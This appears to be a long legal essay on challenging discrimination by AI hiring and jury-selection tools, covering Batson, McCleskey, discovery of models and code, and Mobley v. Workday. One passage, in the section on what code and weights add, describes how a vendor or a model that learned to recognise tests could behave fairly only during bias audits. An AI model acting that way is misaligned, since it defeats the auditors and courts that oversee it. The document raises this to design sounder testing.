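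Helen Feeney made a similar argument in Massachusetts, saying that a preference for veterans was "inherently nonneutral" because the military had kept women out. The Court replied that this merely restated the effect of the preference. She might have had trouble in Europe too, because some women are veterans and many men are not, whereas pregnancy excludes men. Postcodes and colleges are usually linked to race more loosely than pregnancy is to sex, so in both legal systems their use will mostly fall under the rules on disparate impact or indirect discrimination.

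Using a proxy can still amount to disparate treatment if someone chose it to exclude people, as American businesses did when they refused services to neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. In software, several features together can also reveal a trait that none of them reveals alone, and Weerts and colleagues warn that developers may not notice this.

They also discuss a definition by Prince and Schwarcz that depends on why a feature is useful. An insurer could charge more to members of a support group for Huntington's disease, a genetic condition. Membership helps predict medical costs because it reveals who has the gene. A hiring tool that rewards a wide vocabulary might disadvantage religious applicants, if education tends to widen vocabulary and weaken faith. But the tool would be using vocabulary as a sign of education, and vocabulary would be just as useful if it revealed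 nothing about religion. This distinction is probably as close as software comes to the line drawn in *Feeney*. If a feature is useful only because it reveals race, the tool is relying on race, even if nobody chose the feature for that reason.

Editing an application will not always show whether a tool uses a proxy. Suppose a tool for hiring programmers gives a lot of weight to years of experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the subject listed on the application would barely change the score. But people who study computer science usually start programming earlier, so an applicant who had taken that degree would have had more experience and a higher score. Whether the tool uses degree subject as a proxy depends on whether a court considers a change to the application or a change to the degree the applicant took.

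### Statistics and *McCleskey*

A challenger who cannot run paired tests will have to rely on statistics about outcomes, and the main obstacle to proving purpose that way is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white victim during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus and two other professors of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. Defendants had received the death penalty in these shares of cases:

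| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

According to the Court, one of the study's models showed that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence, even after adjusting for 39 other factors.

The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and rejected the claim by five votes to four. Justice Powell, who had written *Batson* a year earlier, held that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The study combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each with different members who could weigh almost anything about the defendant and the crime. The state had no practical way to rebut the study, because lawyers cannot call jurors to testify about why they reached a verdict. McCleskey's expert had conceded that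 statistics about averages could not show whether race decided a given case.

Powell said that employers were different because an employer's decisions over time were "fairly attributable" to it, job qualifications gave courts a common standard for comparing applicants, and the employer had a chance to explain the figures. He also distinguished *Batson*, where a prosecutor answers for his own recent strikes, not for the past conduct of scores of other prosecutors.

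*Beyond Intent* uses these distinctions to argue that *McCleskey* does not rule out challenges to risk scores. An algorithm is one uniform decision-maker, so a successful challenge would cast doubt only on the cases in which courts had used it. The state could also explain the factors behind a score at least as well as a prosecutor can explain a strike.

This is a good answer to the point about hundreds of juries, but it works better for hiring than for sentencing. Many different judges decide what to do with a COMPAS score, so a study of sentences would again combine many people's decisions. The hiring tool in the running example applied one method to all 1,000 applicants, assuming nobody changed the model or its instructions partway through. If the challenger could also rerun her own application, she would have evidence about her own case, which McCleskey did not have about his.

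But neither the Note's reply nor a rerun shows a discriminatory purpose. Powell reasoned that an unexplained disparity in one employer's decisions can indicate "a consistent policy". A hiring tool may well apply a consistent policy, but the challenger would still have to show that the employer meant it to disadvantage Black applicants, or persuade the court that the employer's intent does not matter.

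### When the tool favours minority applicants

*Batson* protects every group. *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) extended the rule to sex in a paternity case where a lawyer had struck men from the jury. Since *Ames*, majority-group workers can also sue under Title VII on the same terms as anyone else. Several recent tests found that AI models favoured minority and female applicants, so the person challenging an AI decision could well be a white man.

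He might find a purpose easier to prove. Few vendors would record a plan to reject Black applicants, but some may have recorded that they adjusted a tool to advance more of them. Such a vendor could cite *Feeney* and say that it wanted to help Black applicants and accepted that white applicants would lose out. That defence is weak when the number of interviews is fixed, because advancing more applicants from one group then means rejecting more from the others. Justice Marshall warned in *Feeney* that wanting to benefit one group does not rule out wanting to disadvantage another. The defence would be even weaker if the tool added points for race, since a racial classification is presumptively invalid whatever its motive.

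*Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that many corrections are lawful because they do not treat individuals differently by race. A designer who fills gaps in the data on Black applicants, or chooses a less biased outcome to predict, is removing an unfair obstacle. Because no single model is the correct one, a white applicant is not necessarily entitled to the result an earlier version would have given him.

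The law is less certain if a model uses race when scoring someone, though Kleinberg and colleagues show why a designer might want this. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for Black students than they deserve. Only a model that knows applicants' race can learn that Black students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, which came after their paper, makes such an adjustment harder to defend.

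### A lawyer who follows software's advice

Some lawyers now use AI tools to choose their strikes, which brings the problem of purpose back to jury selection. Serra (2026), in *Stacking the Deck*, describes commercial products that profile, score and rank prospective jurors and recommend whom to exclude. The products rely on neutral-looking information such as zip codes, surnames and ways of speaking, which can all be proxies for race. Serra also reports that, in testing, the tools gave users advice on avoiding *Batson* objections.

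The ratings may not be very good. In the ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors*, the trial consultant Richard Gabriel praises AI's data gathering but doubts its evaluations of people. A juror's job as a manager, for instance, is weak evidence that the juror has the personality to lead a jury.

Suppose a prosecutor's tool rates jurors from 1 to 10 and he strikes the six with the lowest ratings, four of whom are Black. When the judge asks for his reasons, he cites the ratings. Under *Purkett*, that explanation might well pass step two. At step three, comparing jurors would help him, because he kept no white juror with a lower rating. If he sincerely relied on the tool and did not know how it worked, it is hard to say he had a discriminatory purpose, even if the tool had lowered the jurors' ratings because of their surnames. Serra concludes that *Batson* becomes obsolete when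 lawyers delegate strikes to such tools.

That is a little too pessimistic. Kleinberg and colleagues note that well-kept records can show exactly when a person overrode an algorithm. If the prosecutor followed the tool's advice to strike Black jurors but ignored it for white jurors with the same ratings, the defence would have a better comparison than most transcripts provide. Judges could also insist on Justice Powell's original requirement of a reasonably specific explanation, and make the lawyer explain what a rating was based on.

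Legal ethics rules may also apply to a lawyer who did not mean to discriminate. In July 2025 the American Bar Association's ethics committee considered a program that ranks jurors in a discriminatory way without the lawyer knowing. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*, lawyers should use due diligence to understand in general terms how such a program works. They commit misconduct if they know, or reasonably should know, that their strikes are unlawful. Spahn, who summarises such opinions, adds that a client's instructions are no defence.

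Carelessness is easier to prove than purpose, but the ethics rule applies only if the strike was unlawful. If only the lawyer's own purpose counts, a strike made honestly on a tool's advice may be lawful. The committee's example makes the most sense if the way a tool works can make a strike discriminatory.

Serra does not want to ban these tools, which could give public defenders analysis that only wealthy litigants could previously afford. Serra would have courts stop looking for intent and apply an objective standard based on the pattern of strikes. This resembles Washington's rule, under which the judge asks how a strike would look to an informed observer, so a lawyer's ignorance of the software would be no excuse. But one trial contains few strikes, often too few to show much unless the judge can also see how the tool rated jurors in other trials.

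Serra would also expand dismissals for cause, so that lawyers depend less on peremptory strikes. That might just move the discrimination to dismissals for cause, because trial judges in North Carolina removed nonwhite jurors for cause more often than white ones. Serra's remaining proposal, compulsory audits of jury selection tools, is more promising. An auditor could change only the surname or zip code in a juror's profile and see whether the rating moved, without having to find out what the lawyer or vendor intended.

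## How much access does the procedure need, and do courts grant it?

A procedure modelled on *Batson* needs the deployer's records and a way to run the version of the tool that made the decision. It usually does not need source code or weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. For example, an auditor can change the surname in a juror's profile without seeing a jury tool's code, but only if somebody lets the auditor run the tool. Challenges to other AI decisions also depend on this cooperation. Courts do not reliably order even this much access, and when they do, it can take years.

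### The prosecution's notes in *Foster v. Chatman*

*Batson* objections have sometimes needed the other side's files too, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). Timothy Foster, a Black man, was tried for murder in Georgia in 1987. Five of the 42 qualified jurors were Black. The judge excused one of them for cause, and the prosecutor, Stephen Lanier, struck the other four. He gave 11 reasons for striking Marilyn Garrett and eight for striking Eddie Hood. The trial judge accepted his reasons, the jury sentenced Foster to death, and Georgia's highest court upheld the conviction.

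During a later challenge, Foster requested the prosecution's file under Georgia's Open Records Act and received 103 pages. Someone in the district attorney's office had highlighted the Black jurors' names in green on four copies of the jury list. One of the prosecutors had written a list of six "definite NO's", and the first five were the five Black jurors. The list disproved Lanier's claim to the trial court that Garrett was merely "questionable" and that he decided to strike her at the last minute because another juror's dismissal had left him with a spare strike.

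Other evidence had been available since the trial. Lanier had called Garrett too young at 34, but he accepted eight white jurors under 36. He also objected to her divorce, but accepted three of the four divorced white jurors. He said that Hood's son had been convicted of "basically the same thing" as Foster, but the son had stolen hubcaps from a parked car. The trial judge had heard at least one comparison, between Hood and white jurors who also had sons near Foster's age, and had rejected it because Hood's son had a conviction. The notes made such innocent explanations much harder to believe.

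The state argued that nobody knew who had written some of the notes, but the U.S. Supreme Court considered them anyway and gave some of them less weight because of the uncertainty. Foster was lucky to have the file. Coward's *U.S. Supreme Court Strikes Down Racial Discrimination in Jury Selection* quotes a journalist who thought the case strange partly because of Georgia's "strange open records laws". Such laws generally apply to public bodies, so they would rarely help someone rejected by a private employer.

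In a dispute about software, the nearest equivalent of Foster's file would be emails about the tool's design, earlier drafts of its instructions, and the results of any bias tests. These could show whether anyone planned the discrimination. Rerunning the tool cannot show that, and the code and weights probably could not either, unless a designer had written the discrimination into the code as a rule.

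### What each step needs

For the rejected applicant in the running example, the minimum would be as follows.

| Step | What the employer would have to supply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| One: raising an inference | The number of applicants and the number advanced in each racial group, or enough query access for a paired test | Showing a gap that calls for an explanation |
| Two: giving a reason | Her application as the tool received it, her score, the pass mark, and any reasoning the tool wrote at the time | Holding the employer to the reason that applied when the tool rejected her |
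| Three: testing the reason | Query access to the version that rejected her, with the same prompt and settings; similar applications that the tool advanced, with each applicant's race recorded but identifying details removed | Rerunning her application and comparing her with other people |

The procedure has to use the original prompt and settings, including the level of randomness, because changing either could alter the result.

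All of this depends on the employer having kept records before anyone complained, and organisations often have not. The tenant-screening company CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants whom its software had matched with a criminal record, so no court order could have produced figures on race for all applicants, as Cen and colleagues point out in their review of court disputes over automated systems. In the newspapers' copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspapers learned nearly a year after the suit began that the company had not been preserving records of its models' output.

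### What code and weights would add

Code can reveal a mistake that the description of a method leaves out. For example, a formula may be sound while the program drops some of the data. An expert who has a model's weights can keep running it after the vendor has withdrawn it, and can try experiments like the one in which Karvonen and Marks neutralised a pattern that tracked race. But nobody can find the reason for rejecting an applicant just by reading billions of weights. The code that runs a language model is not much help either, because much the same code could run a fair model or a biased one.

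Code may also be useless without data. Houston's school district decided which teachers to dismiss using EVAAS, a secret system that scored teachers on their students' test results. When teachers sued, their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. Each score depended on the results of other teachers and students across the state, so correcting one could change all the others. A tool that ranks applicants against each other would create similar problems.

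Simple systems are easier to examine. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. The court ordered the state to disclose the weight given to each factor and the data behind the formula. That was enough to examine how the formula worked, and in 2016 the court ordered the state to redesign it. The plaintiffs had also asked for records of tests for accuracy and bias, but the state had never run such tests.

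For a complicated tool, outside testing can go further than swapping names. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed a program that searches for an imaginary applicant who closely resembles a real one but receives a very different score. For a real applicant i and an imaginary one i′, the scoring system P passes if

distance between P(i) and P(i′) ≤ f(distance between i and i′),

where f sets how far the scores may differ for a given difference between the applicants. In their invented example, a university's software gives a low score to a woman named Alexa. The program finds that an otherwise identical applicant would have done much better with a degree from the university ranked just below hers. Most of the students at Alexa's university are people of colour. The program finds this without the scoring system's code, but someone has to decide which applicants count as similar, the same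 problem judges face when they compare jurors.

Biewer and colleagues also describe a danger in relying on outside tests. For more than ten years, carmakers sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. A vendor could do the same with a standard bias test. Inspectors might find the code that detects the test if a programmer had written it, but a model that had learned to recognise tests would have no such line of code. Testers are less likely to be fooled if they alter real applications without telling the vendor which ones.

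### Having to justify access before getting it

Suppose the applicant wants to run a paired test, and the employer replies that there is no evidence the tool responds to race. She could show that it does by running the test, but she needs access to the tool to run it. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22 and call private control over such evidence the "privatization of proof".

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that developers and deployers usually have and challengers lack: the model, the data, design documents, usage logs, expertise, computing power, and testing infrastructure. The last three get less attention in legal disputes, although query access is of little use to someone who cannot design a test or pay for one. They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a challenger who can run enough tests may not need the code, and good documents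 may make up for limited testing.

They started with disputes they knew about and added others from a casebook, news reports and legal searches. Because the sample is not representative, it shows which arguments companies and agencies use but not how often those arguments succeed.

One common argument against granting access is that the software did not make the decision. Canada's immigration department uses Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that displays visa applicants' details in a spreadsheet and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), applicants who had been refused a study permit and visa argued that this display had constrained the officer's judgement. The court accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way of organising information. It therefore saw no need for the spreadsheets, which the department deleted every day, and considered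 the officer's working notes marginally relevant at best. The court also held that a separate tool that could assign risk scores was irrelevant because the applicants had not received a score.

The court's view of the risk score was reasonable, and the spreadsheet mostly repeated information already in the file. But a display can influence a decision by what it leaves out or puts first, and the applicants could not show that this had happened without seeing the display. The judge remarked that deleting everything daily "may not reflect best practice". In the hiring example, logs could settle a similar dispute. If the manager interviewed most of the 168 people the tool advanced and none of the 832 it rejected, the tool made the decision that mattered to the challenger.

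American insurers have made the same argument with less success. Two Black homeowners sued State Farm, alleging that it subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. State Farm admitted to using almost two dozen automated tools on claims, but said that individual employees decided how to handle each one. In the first stage of discovery, the company produced about 14,700 pages, none of which contained data on individual claims. It then argued that the evidence already showed that the homeowners could not sue on behalf of other customers. In June 2025 the judge refused to rule on that before the next stage of discovery.

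In *Lokken*, families sued UnitedHealth over a tool that predicted how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth called the tool a guide for doctors. The families alleged that the company set targets to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the tool's prediction and disciplined employees who departed from them. The court let the families have documents about the tool's design and use but not its source code or data. Refusing the code was sensible because the dispute was about whether doctors were free to disagree with the tool, but the data could have shown how often they disagreed.

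Companies and agencies also plead secrecy, privacy and expense. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, and for nearly two years no human was involved. State auditors later reviewed more than 22,000 of its findings and concluded that 93 per cent involved no fraud. When claimants sued the contractors who built MiDAS, the contractors said its decision rules were trade secrets. The agency said other claimants' files were confidential and that reviewing the contractors' emails would cost $1.5 million. The court rejected these objections, but by then several contractors' mailboxes had been deleted, some after a legal instruction to preserve them. The court also barred the claimants' expert on algorithms from testifying, because their lawyers had not followed the rules for disclosing his evidence.

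### Twenty-one refusals in 24 cases

The review's only systematic count of court decisions on access concerns TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures too small or complicated for ordinary laboratory methods. It estimates how much better the DNA evidence fits the suspect than it would fit an unrelated person. Cen and colleagues found 24 American cases in which the two sides fought over access to the program's source code, and courts refused it in 21. The outcome hardly depended on which legal test for scientific evidence the court applied.

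In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused the defence access to TrueAllele's source code, reasoning that the defence expert already understood the program's method from patents and published articles. The court treated knowing how a program should work as a substitute for checking whether it works that way.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask found along his escape route. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution that the program had about 170,000 lines of code. He estimated that reading them all at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

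Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert look at the code under video surveillance, with only pen and paper for notes and an automatic $1 million fine for breaking the agreement. The expert said these terms would prevent a proper review. The New Jersey Appellate Division ordered access under a protective order, which lets the other side inspect secret material but forbids sharing it. The court required a defendant to show a "particularized need" for the code, and told judges to consider whether the request had a rational basis, how specific it was, how to protect the company's secrets, and any other relevant facts.

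Pickett met this requirement with evidence about other programs. New York City's medical examiner had used a program called FST in thousands of prosecutions, until a federal judge released its code and reviewers found that it did not work as intended. The judges in *Pickett* also cited coding errors in a competing program, STRmix. Its maker, STRmix (2021), replied that some of what the court had been told about the software was incorrect. But the evidence about FST was enough to show that published descriptions and studies can miss errors in the code. TrueAllele's own studies could not settle whether its code had such errors, because Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones and all the studies that the state cited were of earlier versions.

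Pickett's lawyers escaped the Catch-22 because an earlier court had opened a similar program to inspection. A job applicant might escape it by citing published tests of the model behind a hiring tool. She would have a weaker claim to the code than Pickett, though, because she does not face prison and needs the code less. Pickett needed it because nobody can check a likelihood ratio for one DNA sample against the truth. The applicant only has to prove that her score changes with race, not what the correct score should have been, and she can test for that change by running the tool.

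### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test judges could use to settle these disputes. A request passes the first step only if the challenger could not prove her case with what she already has but could prove it with everything the other side has. In the running example, the applicant has her rejection and perhaps some figures on outcomes, and she cannot use these to show whether race affected her score. The employer and vendor can run the tool, so her request would pass this step.

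The second question could hurt a challenger if the employer never recorded applicants' race. If she needed figures for each group, she could not prove her case even with full access, and her request would fail because the employer kept poor records. She would do better to ask for a paired test, which does not need those records.

Next, the judge compares the access she wants with the minimum needed to reproduce the basis of her claim. For a rejected job applicant, Cen and colleagues suggest that this minimum might be query access, information about how the employer uses the tool, including its prompt, and an anonymised sample of applications. Her request passes if

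benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access.

The risk is what the employer or vendor could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the minimum access is worth $60,000 to the challenger and carries a 1 per cent chance of exposing secrets worth $2 million. The risk is then $20,000, and the ratio of benefit to risk is 3. If she also asks for the reasoning the tool wrote about other applicants, the benefit might rise to $100,000 and the risk to $25,000. The ratio is then 4, and she gets that reasoning. If she instead asks for the minimum plus the weights and source code, the benefit might be $90,000 and the risk $500,000. The ratio is then 0.18, so she does not get the weights and source code.

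Finally, the employer can propose an alternative, such as testing by a neutral expert. The alternative must be just as useful for proving the plaintiff's claim, and its ratio of benefit to risk must be no lower. An employer that values secrecy above all could refuse access and let the court draw a conclusion against it.

I doubt judges could measure the quantities in this comparison. Much of the information about risk would come from the vendor, which has an incentive to exaggerate. If the vendor doubled all its risk estimates, both ratios would halve and the result would stay the same. But it could still defeat a request by exaggerating only the risk of the extra material.

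Measuring the benefit is harder. Cen and colleagues define it as what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access herself, since nobody can know in advance how much the evidence would help her. But to query her own copy of a large model, she would first have to build one. If that cost $50 million, the ratio of benefit to risk for minimum access would be 2,500. Adding the tool's written reasoning would raise the benefit only slightly and the risk by a quarter, so the ratio would fall to about 2,000. The judge would then have to refuse the reasoning, even if it was the most useful evidence in the case.

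The minimum is a better idea than the division because it guarantees the challenger some access and gives the judge a reason to refuse a request for full access. But what it includes should depend on what she has to prove. Query access may be enough to show that her score changes with race. If the court also requires proof that someone intended this, the minimum should include emails and design documents, which companies guard closely.

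A judge who is unsure how useful access would be could order a small amount first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination suit, the employer objected to the cost of recovering old emails from backup tapes. The court had it restore a sample, then allowed more and made the employee pay part of the cost. A judge could similarly allow a hundred runs of the challenger's application under each of two names before deciding whether to allow more.

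### When the employer refuses

If the employer will not allow the test, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. *Johnson* already lets a judge count a prosecutor's silence against him. For software, the inference should be specific, because an employer could much more easily ignore a vague warning that its refusal may count against it. If an employer refuses a paired test, for example, the judge could assume that the test would have shown the challenger doing better under a white-sounding name.

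American federal courts can already treat a disputed fact as proved when a party disobeys an order to produce evidence. But when electronic records have been lost, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a judge presume that they were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. An employer that deletes its logs every night, long before anyone thinks of suing, would usually avoid that presumption. A duty to keep records would therefore need its own rule letting courts presume that the missing records were unfavourable when an employer ignores the duty.

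The employer may say that it would cooperate but the vendor refuses. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the vendor and its customers each said that the other controlled the applicants' records. An inference against the employer seems fair in that situation, because the employer chose the vendor and could have insisted on access in the contract, while the applicant had no say in either decision.

The judge in the Houston case suggested another remedy. If a public agency bases important decisions on a secret algorithm that people cannot meaningfully contest, a court can stop the agency from using it without exposing the vendor's code. The case later settled on similar terms, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. That protects future teachers, but it rests on the constitutional right to due process, which does not normally bind private employers.

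European law gives challengers more help than *Batson* does. Once someone establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Under *Batson*, the burden of persuasion stays with the challenger throughout. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer gave workers individual pay supplements under a system they could not understand, and men earned nearly 7 per cent more than women on average. The CJEU held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of workers, the employer must prove that the system is not discriminatory.

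By analogy, if a hiring tool that nobody can explain advances 20 per cent of white applicants but 12 per cent of Black ones, that should be enough to shift the burden. But the challenger would need those figures, as the woman in *Danfoss* needed the averages. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) adds that European courts have no fixed threshold and decide case by case which statistics count. A challenger therefore could not be sure in advance that her evidence was enough. The paper recommends a standard set of statistics for disputes about automated decisions, which judges would remain free to interpret.

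In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU considered an applicant who had no figures to support her claim. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer in Germany, applied twice for a job whose requirements she appeared to meet. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that she had no right to that information, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could help raise a presumption of discrimination, along with her qualifications and the lack of interviews. The German courts still ruled against her in the end. *Meister* therefore gives employers a reason to answer an applicant's questions, but their silence alone is not enough to prove a case.

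### Who would rule, and how soon?

A judge can rule on a *Batson* objection within minutes, having just watched the lawyers question the jurors. Nobody watches a hiring tool reject an applicant, and a rejected applicant in the United States would normally have to file a complaint with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, then wait for a court to rule. The Idaho plaintiffs sued in 2012 and got their main ruling in 2016. One group of people accused of fraud through MiDAS reached a settlement in 2024, about nine years after the agency stopped using the system to decide cases without human involvement. An employer could replace its hiring tool several times during a delay that long.

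The evidence needs protecting long before a final ruling. Within days of a complaint, a judge could order the employer and vendor to keep the relevant version, prompt and logs. A neutral expert could then run the paired test, which might take an afternoon once the tool was available. Using an expert would also reduce the risk to the vendor's secrets and address Biewer and colleagues' concern that applicants with unrestricted access could learn to raise their scores without being better candidates. The court could decide the questions about purpose and compensation later, since they take longer to resolve.

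People refused public benefits can usually appeal to a hearing officer, and the Idaho court ordered a plan to let claimants use a copyrighted assessment form as evidence in such appeals. An officer with query access could order a test and restore someone's benefits in weeks. Job applicants have no similar appeal, though a city or federal agency could provide one. The agency would need technical staff and would have to be more thorough than New York City's agency was in checking bias audits.

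An appeals court cannot watch jury selection again, but with a preserved copy of the AI tool, it could have an expert repeat the test and could assess the result nearly as well as the first judge. The fact that no judge saw the original decision therefore matters less than it might seem.

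## Do rules that need no finding of purpose work better?

Even if a court could rerun the employer's tool without limit, it might not learn whether anyone meant to reject Black applicants. Disparate-impact law does not require proof of intent. The challenger has to show that a neutral practice hurts her group, and the employer then has to justify the practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, which claims survived depended on whether they required proof of intent. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, but no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

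### How a disparate-impact case works

The U.S. Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department until Title VII took effect in 1965. It then required workers who wanted to transfer to better jobs to have a high-school diploma or pass two aptitude tests, although white employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs well. The Court held that an employer may not keep a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black workers and has not been shown to relate to the work, whatever the employer intended.

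Congress wrote a procedure for these cases into Title VII in 1991. The worker must prove that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

The steps follow a similar order to *Batson*, but both sides carry heavier burdens. This worker has to prove the disparity and its cause at the start, when a *Batson* objector would only have to raise an inference of discrimination. The employer then has to prove its justification, while a prosecutor at the second stage can give even an implausible reason.

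In the running example, the rates of 20 and 12 per cent would probably establish a disparity. The challenger would normally have to identify the part of the selection process that caused it, but Title VII lets a court treat the process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This exception suits a model that combines dozens of features into one score.

The employer must now provide evidence that the tool predicts accurately, such as a comparison between applicants' scores and their later performance. The challenger can dispute the performance records if they come from managers who underrate Black workers. Suppose the employer still proves its claim, but the challenger's expert builds a version of the tool that produces equally good results and advances the same total of 168 applicants, of whom 108 are white (18 per cent of white applicants) and 60 are Black (15 per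 cent of Black applicants). The impact ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.83, and the employer would lose if it refused to switch.

These invented cases show where the two procedures part ways:

| What the evidence shows | *Batson*-style ruling | Disparate-impact ruling | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks everyone down equally for a break in employment. Black applicants have more breaks, and breaks do not predict poor work. | The employer wins, because its reason is neutral and true | The challenger wins | **No** |
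| The same, but breaks do predict poor work and no fairer tool performs as well. | The employer wins | The employer wins | Yes |
| The tool marks people down for Black-sounding names, which produces a large gap. | The challenger wins, unless the court requires a human purpose | The challenger wins | Usually |
| A small employer advances 15 of 75 white and 6 of 50 Black applicants. Reruns show that the challenger's name cost her an interview. | The challenger wins, unless the court requires a human purpose | The challenger may lose, because the gap could be chance | **No** |

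Disparate impact is therefore the stronger claim against a useless requirement applied to everyone equally, but a *Batson*-style procedure could do more for one person at a small firm. Title VII also limits what a worker can recover for disparate impact. She can get lost pay and an order changing the practice, but not the compensation for distress or the punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

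### *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. According to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and that every application had failed. He said he sent one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He had not seen the software's code and did not know who had got the jobs.

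Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability go ahead. She compared his record of rejections to one employer rejecting 100 similar, qualified applicants. The comparison is generous to him, because any weakness in his résumé would affect all his applications. A rejection at night suggests automation but doesn't show discrimination. At that stage, though, he needed only a plausible claim.

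She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, although he had plausibly alleged that he was qualified and that the software could work out his race and age from his college and graduation year. He argued that Workday knew of its tools' effects, but knowing of a bad effect does not establish intent, a distinction drawn in *Feeney*. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* wrongly lists these disparate-treatment claims among those that survived. The order allows Mobley to ask to reinstate them if discovery produces evidence of intent.

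The low threshold at *Batson*'s first step might have served him better on this point. Judge Lin thought it plausible that the tools were rejecting him because of a protected trait. Under a procedure modelled on *Johnson*, evidence supporting that inference would have been enough to require someone to explain the rejections, and the court would have considered purpose only afterwards.

The order also helps with the question of whose purpose counts. Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents, and Judge Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue those employers for intentional discrimination unless the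 employers knew. Without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable for the scheme. A company that only supplies a spreadsheet or an email service is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

In May 2025, the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. Workday objected that they had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Judge Lin replied that qualification is not an element of a disparate-impact claim, and that the applicants shared an alleged injury, having to compete on unequal terms. The group could include people whose fit with a job was labelled "low" by Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, but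 the judge did not consider the group's possible size a reason not to notify people. In July 2025 she refused to exclude applicants screened by technology that Workday had recently acquired, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

More of the claims survived in 2026. On 6 March Judge Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had decided the opposite. She dismissed the disability claim of Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, for lack of detail, but allowed her to try again. Hughes then alleged that the software could use medical leave and gaps in employment as proxies for illness. On 22 June the judge let that claim proceed. She also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools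 from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that she rejected another plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the court had not permitted it. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

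### Reaching discovery and finding little there

Mobley's experience shows that a challenger can reach discovery without knowing anything about a system's internals. Mobley relied on rejection emails, their timing and published research on biased algorithms. Getting useful evidence afterwards has been much harder.

Some of the delay was avoidable. In January the same court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) cited evidence that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers had held a list of Workday's customers since October but had not demanded records from any of them.

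Other obstacles would have stopped more energetic lawyers. On 29 May a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled on what Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. Under Workday's standard contract, quoted in CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in that data. Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce. It uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so those reports could show whether it knew of disparities.

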